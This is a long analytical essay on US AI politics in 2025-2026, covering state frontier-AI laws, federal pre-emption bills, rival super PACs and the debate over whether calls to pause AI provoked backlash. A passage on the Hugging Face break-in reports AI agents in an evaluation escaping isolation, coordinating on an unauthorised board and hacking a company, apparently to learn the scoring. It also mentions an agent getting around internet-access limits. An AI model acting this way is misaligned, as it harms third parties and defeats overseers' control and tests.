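States kept passing AI laws while Washington tried to stop them, including the first on frontier AI. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the National Law Review's *U.S. AI Law* (2026). Governor Gavin Newsom signed it exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047. It requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents, but it has no clause like the one on unreasonable risk that alarmed companies in 2024. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act, which also covers frontier developers, in the same month as Trump's order. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

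Republican states pursued AI laws too. Texas passed one in 2025, though the final version was much milder than the first draft, which was modelled on Colorado's law. In Utah, Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator who had worked for Google, proposed requiring developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. His bill passed a House committee without dissent. On 12 February 2026, the White House wrote to the Utah Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable", and the bill died there. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) adds that Fiefia later beat a sitting state senator in the Republican primary with 69.5 percent of the vote.

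The Utah letter is the clearest case of the administration opposing moderate regulation of frontier AI. Fiefia's bill would have asked companies for documents and reports, and it would not have stopped any training run. The letter is also hard to connect to the calls for a pause, because Utah's legislature was conservative and Fiefia presented the bill as one about transparency and children.

### The bargain in Congress

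In March 2026 the White House sent Congress a framework for a "minimally burdensome national standard". On 4 June Representatives Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who in 2024 had called licences "the wrong path", and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a more detailed draft that would have overridden state laws for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Kelley (2026), in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, noted that it would also write existing federal AI programmes into law. Twelve days later, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states, including Fiefia, signed a letter against a three-year freeze, warning that companies would "almost certainly weaponize" it in court.

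Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. It covers only developers of models above 10^26 operations and bars states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on them in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. It would not block laws protecting minors, laws that apply to everyone, or rules for the people who use AI systems. The exemption for laws protecting minors addresses one of the objections that defeated the moratorium.

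Democrats then won both houses of Congress in the November elections, and on 19 November Trahan proposed "floor" pre-emption instead, which would let states keep stricter rules. If the federal law gave a company 15 days to report a dangerous incident, for example, a state could still require a report within three days, which the July version would prevent. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes and that Trahan might go ahead without him. Pre-emption was originally meant to spare companies from differing state rules, but a floor would do little to achieve that.

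State officials have meanwhile become more ambitious. In late September, 26 attorneys general from both parties asked Congress to require safety tests and incident reports without pre-empting state laws, according to Crowell & Moring's *State AG News* (2026). They also asked for international coordination "to manage the pace of AI advancement". That comes close to a demand to slow frontier AI, made by officials whom the pre-emption campaign had set out to restrain.

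At a conference in Washington on 1 December, Fiefia complained that "three years is a lifetime in AI". Matt Schruers, who runs the technology trade association CCIA, was milder than the industry had been in 2025. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) quotes him saying that "preemption for its own sake is not really an objective" and that what mattered was a consistent national approach.

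The pause letter may have influenced one part of this history. California's legislative staff quoted it in support of SB 1047, Thierer cited SB 1047 as an example of what a moratorium must at least prevent, and the FRONTIER Act would end states' power to set frontier rules. In each case, the connection is through a bill for moderate regulation. The moratorium that Congress considered in 2025 covered every kind of AI law, and most of these laws, such as hiring rules and deepfake bans, had nothing to do with the letter. Even if the Institute had never published it, companies would have objected to Colorado's law and to more than a thousand bills, and they would have asked Congress for the same remedy they had sought on privacy.

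## Were the renewed calls of 2025 and 2026 met with another backlash?

The renewed calls met strong opposition, but little of it looks like a backlash. The AI industry's largest political fund started a month before the new campaign, and by December 2026 American policy was moving slowly towards more oversight of frontier AI. If demands to stop AI turn politicians against milder rules, the effect should have been at least as strong this time, because some of the new demands went much further than the six-month pause proposed in 2023.

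### What the new calls asked for

In September 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that nobody knows how to control a system much more intelligent than people, that building one with present methods will cause human extinction, and that governments should therefore agree on a worldwide halt. A month later the Future of Life Institute released a statement asking for a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at nearly every mental task. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence could be safe and the public strongly supported building it. Steve Bannon signed the statement a few months after helping to defeat the moratorium on state AI laws.

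Few people protested in the streets. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* estimated that between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people attended a San Francisco protest against the AI race in March 2026. One demand was that chief executives commit to a pause if everyone else did.

The calls became harder to ignore when people inside the industry joined in. Employees of AI laboratories published the letter "Pacing the Frontier" in July 2026, and on 12 September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI* describes the three steps he proposed. First, laboratories would admit outside evaluators, give them the same access as employees and let them publish their findings. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on how fast capabilities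 grow, which might require governments to relax antitrust law. Third, governments would seek wider agreements, above all with China.

Amodei preferred checkpoints to an open-ended pause. Once a model reached a given level of ability, its developer would need evidence of specific safety properties before developing it further or releasing it. His proposal resembles SB 1047's original ban on training while an unreasonable risk remained.

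He went further on 30 November, when he asked Congress to let the government temporarily halt the development of models that had become too powerful to contain easily, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. He also wanted developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using their latest model to train its successor. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) quotes him as still thinking a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". But he was asking the whole industry to slow down until it met certain conditions, so his essays are mild pause demands in the broad sense.

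On 23 September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, proposed a bill to ban superintelligence (Roll Call, *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, 2026). The ban would be permanent, and a new cabinet-level department would police the industry (Barrett, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, 2026).

Sanders has also called for a moratorium on new data centres, a different proposal that would slow AI indirectly by limiting computing power. Much of its appeal is to people who are worried about their electricity bills and may never have thought about extinction.

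### Money that arrived before the calls

Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, started in August 2025, before the book and the superintelligence statement came out, so neither can have provoked it. The calls of 2023 might have. Slashdot's *Pro-AI Group Launches First of Many Attack Ads for US Election* excerpts a Washington Post report that the group wanted "to quash a philosophical debate" about whether AI could overpower humanity. The group would also oppose candidates "perceived as slowing down AI development". Nothing else known about the group connects it as directly with the people who want to slow AI.

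That was the newspaper's description, though. In its own announcement, Leading the Future (2025) said it would support candidates who favoured a "consistent national regulatory framework for AI". According to *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026), some reporters read this phrase as a euphemism for stopping states from enforcing their AI laws. The group appeared within two months of the Senate's 99–1 vote against the moratorium on those laws, and that vote is a more obvious trigger than a letter from 2023. Its organisers could also copy Fairshake, the cryptocurrency super PAC that Andreessen Horowitz had helped to fund. Josh Vlasto, one of the group's two leaders, had been Fairshake's spokesman.

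By 29 October 2026, the main super PAC had received about $125.79 million, according to Federal Election Commission filings cited in Truthdig's *Data Center Group Spent Millions to Influence Ohio Election* (2026). Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, their firm gave $50 million, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave $12.5 million each. Those five donations make up more than 99 percent of the total. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reported in April 2026 that the network claimed more than $140 million, including its affiliates.

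Meta set up its own super PAC, the American Technology Excellence Project, partly to counter state regulation of AI. Gold (2025) also reports, in *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*, that two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, founded the opposing network, Public First. It wants transparency rules for frontier developers, tighter export controls on chips, and no pre-emption of state laws. After the June primaries, Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* reported that one of Public First's groups, Public First Action, had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic. Some of that group's other donors are anonymous.

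So the fight was partly between rival companies. According to the Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026), OpenAI wanted only the federal government to regulate AI, while Anthropic supported the stricter laws of New York and California. Both companies say they are independent of the super PACs, and both were preparing to go public. Neither side's donors wanted AI development to stop.

The White House disliked Leading the Future too, at least at first. An unnamed person close to Trump told NBC News in October 2025 that it was a "slap in the face" for AI companies to fund a group that had hired a former aide to the Democratic Senate leader. According to Popular Information's *The AI industry's $100 million play to influence the 2026 elections*, the warning worked, since the group's first advertisements supported a Trump loyalist in Texas and attacked a Democrat in New York.

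Many of the advertisements did not mention AI. One for an Oregon Democrat praised her for standing up to big pharmaceutical companies, and the one for the Texan, Chris Gober, promised to "defeat China". The donors had the money to campaign against a pause on television, so their choice of other subjects suggests they did not think voters were frightened of a halt to AI.

### The campaign against Alex Bores

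The Democrat in New York was Alex Bores, a state legislator who wrote the RAISE Act. The version the legislature first passed required companies with revenue above $100 million to publish safety protocols, report serious incidents, and make sure their models did not create an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or of losses above $1 billion. Bores was running for Congress in Manhattan, and Leading the Future made him its first target.

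Its advertisement said Bores would empower "dysfunctional bureaucrats", crush innovation and cost New York jobs. It also said that groups funded by Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted cryptocurrency fraudster, were behind him. Popular Information called the claim about Bankman-Fried inaccurate. Bores had taken donations from people connected with effective altruism, a movement whose groups Bankman-Fried had supported before his arrest. Opponents had been attacking the safety movement over its donors since 2023. The complaints about bureaucrats and jobs were older and could have been made about almost any regulation.

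Bores lost the primary on 23 June to another state legislator, Micah Lasher. With 85 percent of votes counted, Lasher led 39.1 percent to 35 percent. According to HR NEWS, Leading the Future's network had spent roughly $8.2 million against Bores, and Public First's network had spent about $13.2 million supporting him. A super PAC backed by former mayor Michael Bloomberg spent another $10 million on Lasher, who also had the support of the governor and the retiring congressman.

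Some of Bores's supporters thought the industry's opposition had helped him. In Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026), Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, says that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, and that the backlash against its spending "elevated Bores to within a few thousand votes" of a seat. Bores made a similar claim when he conceded, saying that the "AI oligarchs" had learned how ready people were to push back (WYSU, 2026). Neither is a neutral witness, and $13 million of advertising in his favour may have helped Bores as much as anger at his opponents did. But the industry's spending did provoke a counter-mobilisation by people who wanted more regulation. Public First was founded in response to Leading the Future, and its backers kept giving after the industry singled out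 one candidate.

After the primary, OpenAI's own employees protested about Brockman's donations, and he withdrew from a plan to give another $25 million. The investor Ron Conway, the only Democratic donor the super PAC had named, distanced himself from it in October and said he would not give again.

### "Just something doomers wanted"

The clearest attack on moderate regulation as the work of doomers came during discussions within the government. In the spring of 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company restricted who could use it. In a June essay Amodei wrote that such models had made the risks of AI "undeniable". Officials then spent weeks drafting an executive order that would let companies voluntarily submit their most advanced models to national security agencies for testing, up to 90 days before release.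 Anthropic and OpenAI indicated their approval.

Trump was due to sign the order on Thursday 21 May with technology executives present, but he postponed the signing hours beforehand, after speaking to Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, who had left his post as the White House's AI adviser in March. An unnamed source told reporters that Sacks "hated" the order, and that it was unnecessary and "just something doomers wanted", according to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order*. Trump said he did not want anything to get in the way of America's lead over China.

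The source applied the label to voluntary tests that were clearly not a halt and that two of the companies involved supported. But the objections Sacks reportedly made in private were more specific. *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) cites a Politico report that he feared the tests would become a licence in practice and slow the release of new models, and that a later president could easily make them compulsory. Investors had made the same objection to licences in 2023, and it would have applied to this order even without Yudkowsky's book.

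Musk's part makes it harder to see these calls as a reaction to pause campaigners, because he signed the 2023 letter. Some of Trump's supporters also wanted a much stricter order. That week Bannon and more than 60 others had signed an open letter asking Trump to test and approve powerful models before release. The Future of Life Institute published a poll in which 87 percent of Republican voters favoured letting the government block models that threatened national security. The figure deserves some caution because the Institute wanted that answer and chose when to publish it, but independent polls also show Republicans worrying about AI.

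Sacks's victory lasted less than two weeks. Fox Business' *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China* reports that in early June Trump signed an order setting up a voluntary framework for companies to share certain advanced models. Sacks then warned against an "FDA for AI", meaning compulsory approval like that required for medicines, and said America was only six to nine months ahead of China. According to Kahn, the government had already blocked Anthropic from giving more companies access to Mythos, which was close to licensing that model.

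Accelerationists were also divided. By late June Trump's technology allies were arguing in public about whether security justified limits on access to the best models, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026). In July a Chinese company, Moonshot AI, released Kimi K3, which beat Anthropic's and OpenAI's models in blind tests of one kind of programming. Sacks used it as evidence against controls. Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) quotes him blaming controls on "hysteria, fear, and companies seeking regulatory capture". Kimi K3, like DeepSeek eighteen months earlier, was more useful to his case than anything pause campaigners had said.

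### The attack on Sam Altman's house

An attack on Altman's house in San Francisco gave opponents far more damaging material than a book title. On 10 April 2026 someone threw a petrol bomb at the house, and police arrested a 20-year-old man outside OpenAI's headquarters. He had written online about extinction from AI and had reportedly posted 34 messages on the public forum of PauseAI, the protest group, over the previous two years. Officers reportedly found a document listing the names and home addresses of other AI executives. PauseAI said that it "unequivocally condemns this attack and all forms of violence".

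The Center for AI Safety had earlier parted with its new director of public engagement, John Sherman, about two weeks after hiring him. Clips had circulated of him saying that a proper reaction to the AI race would be to burn the labs down. He said he regretted the language and had meant shutting them down.

A backlash theory would predict that lobbyists and accelerationists used the attack against the movement, as Andreessen had used Yudkowsky's comments about airstrikes. Transformer's account, published soon afterwards, does not mention any who did. It describes people in AI condemning the violence and strangers on Reddit and Instagram joking about it, some in the attacker's favour. It also quotes Andreessen dismissing publicity about AI risk as "propaganda" paid for with "unaccountable dark money", which is a criticism of the movement's funding. The article was mainly about how the movement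 could broaden its appeal, so some opponents may well have used the attack without appearing in it. But six weeks later, when Trump's advisers argued over the testing order, the reported arguments were about China, licences and "doomers", and no one is on record bringing up the petrol bomb.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

While OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could hack, from 11 to 13 July 2026, they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly released models. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier AI, published a *Brief independent investigation* in August 2026. It reported that about 1,200 agents, which should have been working in isolation, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how the evaluation's scoring worked.

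In his September essay, Amodei acknowledged that the attack had done little tangible damage, but argued that more capable systems behaving in the same way could do far more. The argument was persuasive partly because the behaviour had already occurred. For three years opponents had asked safety campaigners for evidence, and Andreessen had asked whether AI systems were "seizing control of their computers". This case, which OpenAI had produced, came uncomfortably close to that.

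OpenAI then suspended part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, Axios reported in August 2026. OpenAI paused work again in September. The Press Trust of India attributed the second pause to an agent that had got around limits on its internet access, while the Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed US government websites. Reuters reported that month that OpenAI had also shelved the release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Anthropic later delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, which Amodei called "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

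These pauses were shorter and narrower than the one the Institute had asked for in 2023, and each company decided on its own when to restart. The public letters were probably not the main reason the companies paused, since an accident gave them a motive that more than three years of campaigning had not.

The move towards oversight began before the break-in. The White House was already negotiating over tests in May, because of Mythos, and Bannon's letter came two months before the agents attacked anyone. The Hugging Face break-in had more effect on the executives, who went from supporting voluntary tests to asking for a slower pace. It also made it harder for critics to call the danger science fiction.

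### How Trump and Sacks answered Amodei

Altman agreed with Amodei's September essay almost at once. Sacks wrote, "People may be surprised by my response: go ahead," according to ANI's *Frontier AI slowdown debate intensifies as David Sacks urges voluntary action*. He said the two leading companies could stop building their unreleased models without anyone's permission if they thought them too dangerous. Stopping would also be in their own interest, he said, since they could be liable for enormous damages if their products helped with a serious cyberattack. If they refused to slow down without a law, he would see the essay as a bid for regulatory capture, or "an election-season psyop". *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026) presented the reply to conservative readers as a successful challenge.

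Sacks had a point that the companies were free to act, as their own pauses showed, but his argument was weakest on competitors. A company that slows down alone falls behind those that don't, and Google, Meta and xAI were also building frontier models. If the companies agreed to slow down together, they might break antitrust law, which is why Amodei had asked for limited exemptions.

A prominent accelerationist told two companies that they were welcome to slow down, but in the same post he objected to any law that would make them. He even said that pacing would give people time for a better discussion of regulation than Sanders's "shut it all down". Fortune (2026) reported that a month earlier he had called a proposed regulator for frontier AI a "DMV for AI", after the offices where Americans queue for driving licences. If he had opposed ordinary rules because of the prospect of a slowdown,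 he should have preferred the rules to the slowdown.

Jensen Huang was more consistent. He runs Nvidia, which sells the processors that laboratories would stop buying in a pause. He argued publicly against slowing down and for running as fast as possible, according to the Guardian report in Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026).

Trump dismissed the essay's premise. Axios reported in September 2026 that he thought the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART" president. Some House Democrats asked the Speaker to delay the autumn recess until Congress passed safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*, but Congress passed none.

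On 29 September Trump nevertheless signed an accord with Altman, Amodei, Musk, Zuckerberg, Huang and Sundar Pichai of Google. It commits the companies to have internal and external auditors assess the safety of their systems. Trump called it "self-policing", and no court can enforce it. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) notes that it also left open the possibility of regulation. Huang signed it two weeks after telling the industry to run, which suggests it demanded little. Still, Trump had cancelled a duty to report test results in January 2025 because it burdened innovation, so asking the same companies to hire auditors moved him a little towards those who had made the most prominent calls yet to slow AI down.

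### What happened in the midterms

Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November, by at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. Both AI networks claimed successes. The figures in the table come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, and the donors come from the filings and reports above.

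| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Main named donors | Andreessen, Horowitz, their firm, the Brockmans | Anthropic |
| Aim | One light federal framework | Stricter rules |
| Spending on the elections | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
| Spending on the Bores primary | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |
| Candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48, with two races undecided | 10 of 17 |

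Leading the Future's higher success rate means little, because many of its candidates held safe seats and had no particular record on AI. WIRED found that most of its riskier bets lost, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*. The costliest was Darline Graham, a Republican senator in South Carolina, which Trump had carried by 18 points in 2024. Leading the Future spent more than $4.1 million on her. Public First's winners included Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, and Manny Rutinel, an architect of Colorado's AI law.

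Much of the money went on primaries. According to HR NEWS, the Intercept's 29 October analysis of the two networks' federal filings found that they had spent $50.7 million on primaries and then largely stopped. Only 5 percent of their direct spending went to contested general-election races, although Leading the Future still had $34 million in hand. These totals are much lower than those in the table, probably because the Intercept counted only direct spending that the groups had reported by late October. The networks may have had two reasons for pulling back. The Intercept thought they did so once they saw how voters felt about data centres and AI. UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* relays a TechCrunch report in which Leading the Future explained that money goes further in primaries, where candidates are less well known.

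Some candidates backed by Leading the Future still supported AI regulation. The group spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who won the governorship of Florida, but he ended up supporting state AI rules that its funders opposed. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of the group's largest beneficiaries, called for federal guardrails and warned that AI "could also destroy our kids".

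The midterm result does not show that voters wanted to slow AI. The president's party usually loses seats in a midterm, and voters were angry about the cost of living and the war in Iran, as The Straits Times' *US midterms* points out. In an exit poll, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres crucial or a major factor in their choice. But the question combined AI with data centres, and a voter may call several things a major factor. According to HR NEWS, polls before the election showed that voters did not yet rank AI high among the issues that decide their votes.

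### What voters disliked

Public distrust of AI was widespread before most of the new calls. In a Gallup survey published in September 2025, 80 percent of American adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if this slowed development. Two months later the Pew Research Center found almost identical shares of Republicans and Democrats more concerned than excited about AI. By September 2026, 64 percent of Americans thought AI was developing "too fast", according to the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, though the question did not cover whether anyone should stop it.

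In *Data centres to deepfakes*, Birnbaum and Allison trace the public's resentment of AI to the spread of data centres, rising electricity bills and fear of losing jobs. Gallup found in March 2026 that over 70 percent of Americans opposed building AI data centres in their area, and by November 43 cities had voted to restrict them. The resentment had little to do with existential risk, the campaigners' central fear, which came last among the public's worries about AI in every demographic group in a 2025 poll that Transformer cites.

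Politicians adjusted quickly. Trump praised data centres for much of the year, and in August he wrote that towns that rejected them would end up "backwards and poor". His super PAC then sent North Carolina voters a leaflet attacking a Democrat for being open to large data centres, according to Popular Information's *Trump praises data centers*. Democrats in Texas and Ohio used the same issue against Republicans and won, according to *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026).

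Changes in public opinion make it hard to test the backlash claim by comparing 2023 with 2026. In 2023 the people most worried about AI were mostly researchers and philanthropists, and accelerationists could present them as an odd minority. By 2026 anyone who called for regulation had the support of a large and angry public, which had its own reasons for distrusting AI. That distrust could have hidden a real backlash among investors and officials, because politicians who disliked the pause campaigners would still have had to answer to voters angry about data centres.

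### The position in December 2026

The demands kept growing after the election. On 30 November, the same day as Amodei's second essay, Altman and Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes compared with people. By then, Brockman and his wife had given $25 million to a group that opposed candidates for "slowing down AI development". In the first week of December a new group, Irreplaceable, launched a seven-figure campaign, modelled on the 1980s nuclear freeze movement, to halt all frontier AI development. Its director, Phil Aroneanu, said a pause would give Congress time to write good laws.

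Congress had begun drafting AI legislation anyway. Republicans and Democrats formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus with more than two dozen members, and bills in circulation called for mandatory incident reports, continuous independent evaluation of frontier models and a "kill switch" that would let companies stop their own systems. AP reported that some Republicans had joined Democrats in proposals to slow AI development. Lawmakers had not settled whether federal rules should override state laws.

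Passing a law would still be hard. The Democrats would need at least four Republicans to reach 60 votes in the Senate. If Trump vetoed a bill, they would need two-thirds of both houses, or about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. After the election, Leading the Future's spokesman also pointed out that the Democrats would need Republican votes to reach 60, and said that anyone serious about regulation should look for a broad coalition. The group can block a bill without persuading the public that AI is safe, as long as it keeps enough senators from voting for it. Business lobbies were blocking bills this way long before anyone called for a pause.

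## Would milder demands have met less opposition?

Many of the sharpest critics of pause demands also think AI could be very dangerous. They believe that calls for a halt make it harder for others to win modest safety laws. The campaigners reply that the industry fights modest laws too, so nobody gains by asking for less. Events between 2024 and 2026 suggest that both sides are partly right, because only some opponents cared how much a proposal demanded.

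The critics claim that a pause would make AI more dangerous and that asking for one makes moderate regulation less likely. A person can believe either claim without the other. Asking for a badly designed pause might still be useful as an opening bid, and campaigning for a well-designed one might be hopeless. No government has imposed a pause, so only the calls for one could have caused a backlash.

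### Would a pause itself backfire?

In September 2023, effective altruists and people who work on AI risk, all of whom thought AI was dangerous, debated pausing AI online. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, a blogger's summary of the debate, reports that nobody could be found to argue for the six-month pause proposed in the Future of Life Institute's letter, although many participants had signed it. The blogger thought the letter was a compromise that people had signed to show support for something stronger or weaker.

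One objection was that six months was too short to matter, since companies would probably spend longer than that preparing their next large model. Another was what researchers call compute overhang. During a pause, developers would stop training larger models, but chipmakers would keep improving their chips. If the same money bought twice as much computing power every two and a half years, it would buy about 15 percent more after six months and sixteen times as much after ten years. When a ten-year pause ended, developers could jump straight to far more powerful models without building the intermediate ones, from which they might have learned what could go wrong. The overhang objection is therefore weak against the Institute's letter and much stronger against a long pause that eventually ends.

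Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, made the broadest case against a pause. She expected it to push research into illegal laboratories and countries with looser rules, and to make safety researchers ask officials for permission to do their work. She also thought that countries that had paused would be tempted to attack those that had not, and she quoted Eliezer Yudkowsky's line about airstrikes to show where this could lead. Matthew Barnett, another participant, worried that nobody could end a pause, because some temporary bans, such as the one on nuclear tests above ground, had become permanent. Quintin Pope thought the greatest danger was that AI would concentrate power, and he opposed any regulation that left it with a few supposedly safer companies.

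David Manheim, who supported a pause, had answers to some of these objections. He pointed out that countries had agreed to stop making ozone-depleting chemicals and to ban human cloning, and that treaties often do some good even when they fall short of their aims. He wanted a pause only until governments had set up a regulator to examine frontier models. Other supporters preferred to delay a pause until AI was close to being dangerous. If American companies reached that point with China two years behind, they could pause for slightly less than two years and still be ahead. But they would have to know when they had reached it and how far behind China was, and in 2023 nobody could say either with confidence.

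These arguments are about what would happen after governments agreed to a pause, so they can't explain why politicians turned against ordinary AI rules in 2025. Even Belrose's warning that a pause would become a culture-war issue was about the decision to lift it. Manheim's experience of the debate is more relevant. He was surprised to find that many opponents objected to something other than what supporters proposed. Both sides shared most of their assumptions and still misunderstood each other, so senators and lobbyists were unlikely to have understood the proposals any better.

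### Does asking for a pause backfire?

In a January 2025 essay in Palladium, Ben Landau-Taylor argued that people who warn about AI have repeatedly sped it up by convincing others of its power. The investor Peter Thiel, who donated to Yudkowsky's institute, met DeepMind's founder at one of the institute's events and became the company's first investor. Elon Musk and the researcher Ilya Sutskever signed an open letter on AI safety at a Future of Life Institute conference months before they helped to found OpenAI. Landau-Taylor expected the same thing to happen in Washington. He thought a government that came to believe AI was the key to humanity's future would develop it for military purposes, as it had done with other powerful technologies, rather than stop it.

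If this is right, though, asking for less would not help, because it is the belief that AI will be enormously powerful that attracts builders and generals. The extinction statement of May 2023 spread that belief without asking anyone to stop. A campaign for incident reports would spread it too if it justified them by the risk of extinction. The prediction about government has also come only partly true. Private companies were still building the leading models in 2026, and officials alarmed by Anthropic's Mythos neither halted the work nor took it over.

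Anton Leicht wrote two essays in 2025 about how AI safety advocates could lose the support they had. In *AI Safety Policy Can't Go On Like This*, he argued that a bill can pass without public support if it requires little sacrifice from politicians, because both parties can agree to it quietly. He thought AI safety no longer met this condition, because it clashed with the Republicans' deregulation agenda. He warned advocates not to seek "poisoned wins", such as broad state AI laws or alliances with unions against automation. Whenever such a law drove a few start-ups away, he expected opponents to blame the safety movement. He also doubted that calling the same policies "AI security" would fool anyone.

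In that essay, Leicht warned about the downsides of moderate regulation. If opponents judge a proposal by its sponsors' record on SB 1047, they would still be hostile to a milder one from the same people, although it might give them fewer failures to point to.

In his second essay, written that September, Leicht argued that the popular movement some were trying to build would damage AI safety's two political assets. He thought these were experts whom officials respected and a public that already favoured regulation without anyone organising it.

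Leicht expected guilt by association to damage the experts. Few people follow the arguments about AI risk closely, so a protest may be the first thing a politician hears about it. Opponents can then blame research institutes for whatever the protesters do, especially if the same donors fund both. He thought AI safety had already suffered from Sam Bankman-Fried's disgrace, although his fraud had nothing to do with AI.

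Public support would count for less if it looked manufactured, and Leicht thought the Senate's 99–1 vote had depended on that support looking genuine. A senator who hears from 5,000 angry voters cares less about those votes than about the many other people who may feel the same way. If donors had recruited the 5,000, the senator would learn very little from them about wider opinion. Leicht wrote that senior officials in the Trump administration were already watching where safety money went and dismissing advice they could trace to the main donors.

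He also thought a movement would have trouble changing its demands. If one had formed around a halt at the level of GPT-4, or a legal threshold of 10^25 operations, its central demand would have been unworkable by 2025. Experts can drop a proposal when the technology changes, but volunteers who have marched for it may feel betrayed if it is dropped. Road-safety campaigners could move from seat belts to speed limits because everyone could see whether deaths were falling. Nobody can measure whether the risk of extinction is falling, so a movement has no agreed way to decide when its demands are out of date.

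Leicht correctly predicted the kind of attack that opponents made in 2026 on Alex Bores's donors and the movement's "dark money," but they could have made those attacks even if nobody had ever asked for a pause. He recommended narrow groups with a clear constituency, and his best example was Encode, which had combined youth advocacy with work on laws against AI-generated images of child abuse. But Encode also sponsored SB 1047, and its reputation did not protect that bill from attack.

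His fear about public support has not come true so far. The campaign for a halt grew in 2026, but attorneys general from both parties still asked Congress for safety tests, and safety donors clearly did not create the anger over data centres.

### What the campaigners reply

Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, argued in the 2023 debate for taking the case to the public. She said effective altruists had always preferred to work with companies and regulators, and had little confidence in protests or advertisements. But she thought most people in Western democracies disliked AI and wanted to stop it, which gave those who agreed with them an advantage that private meetings did not. Elmore has since argued that the campaign also helps weaker measures by changing what politicians regard as reasonable.

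The quieter approach had won a good deal by 2024. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* credits it with the reporting rules in Biden's executive order, the British testing institute and parts of the EU's AI Act. But Trump revoked the order, and by late 2025 the EU was preparing to weaken and delay its law. Campaigners can reasonably say that modest gains are easy to lose when few voters care about them. Felix De Simone, PauseAI US's organising director, said climate campaigners had learned from their experience with oil companies not to let an industry set the terms of the debate. He wanted to keep the cause bipartisan, unlike climate change, which he thought had become a party issue in America.

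Yudkowsky's colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have a more basic reason not to make milder demands. They believe that superintelligence built with present methods would kill everyone, and if so, requiring safety plans to be published would not change the outcome. Nate Soares has urged people in AI policy to say plainly what they fear. He argues that listeners notice when a speaker is embarrassed by a belief and conclude that it must be foolish.

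This is a good argument for honesty, but it doesn't show that honesty is popular, and it applies only to people who share the institute's view. An advocate who thinks incident reports would reduce the danger can ask for them without hiding anything, and may fairly complain if a louder campaign makes the reports harder to get.

Joseph Miller, who leads PauseAI UK, has taken encouragement from the British abolitionists, who changed public opinion quickly although slavery was deeply embedded in the economy. Their example also supports the case for milder demands. The committee that began the campaign in 1787 chose to attack the slave trade before slavery itself because it thought the smaller demand had a better chance. People whose income depended on the trade still opposed that demand ferociously, and Parliament took twenty years to ban the trade and about another thirty to end slavery in most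 of the empire.

### What happened when the demand was mild

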